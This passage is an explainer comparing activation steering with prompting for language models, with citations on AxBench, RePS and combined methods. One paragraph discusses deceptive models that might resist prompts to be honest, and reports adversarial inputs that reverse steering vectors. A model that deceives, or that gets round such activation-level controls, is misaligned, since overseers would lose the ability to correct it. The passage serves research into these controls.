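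Steering saves space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. How much this matters depends on the length of the prompt it replaces. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that its steering prompts for AxBench averaged 93 tokens, about 1% of Gemma 2's window of 8,192. The saving is larger when the alternative is a prompt with hundreds of worked examples. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) mentions a related problem, that models can drift away from their instructions in long conversations. A steering vector can act on every new token, however long the conversation.

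Users can also adjust a steering coefficient continuously, whereas they have to reword a prompt. However, only part of the coefficient's range is useful. In AxBench, every increase in strength made answers less relevant to the instruction, and at the earlier layers too much strength eventually weakened the concept as well.

Turner and colleagues further suggest that steering might bring out abilities that no prompt can. For example, a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians would learn both eloquence and mathematics, but it may never combine them because nobody in its training data did. Adding a vector for eloquence while it writes about mathematics might make it combine them. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their experiments on topic, toxicity and sentiment don't test it.

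The most important safety argument for steering may be that a model can't ignore an edit to its activations as it might ignore an instruction. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* makes this point about deceptive models, which might not become honest when prompted to. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which introduced the RePS method, offers some support in a milder setting. Its trained edits could suppress a concept even under attacks that defeated instructions in the prompt. However, Hao and colleagues found inputs that reversed the effect of contrastive steering vectors, so steering is also vulnerable to attack.

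Users can also apply both at once. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined a prompt with a trained edit at a single layer, the larger Gemma followed 93.1% of format instructions, compared with 85.7% for the prompt alone, and its answers stayed about as coherent.

Steering is also useful as an experiment, whether or not it beats a prompt. A successful edit shows that a particular direction has a causal effect on the text, at least for the inputs tested, which a successful prompt can't show. Jørgensen and Hansen value steering mainly for this reason. They describe it as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product but can confirm that a researcher has labelled a feature correctly. A plain average is better evidence for this purpose than a trained edit, even if the trained edit scores higher, as explained earlier.
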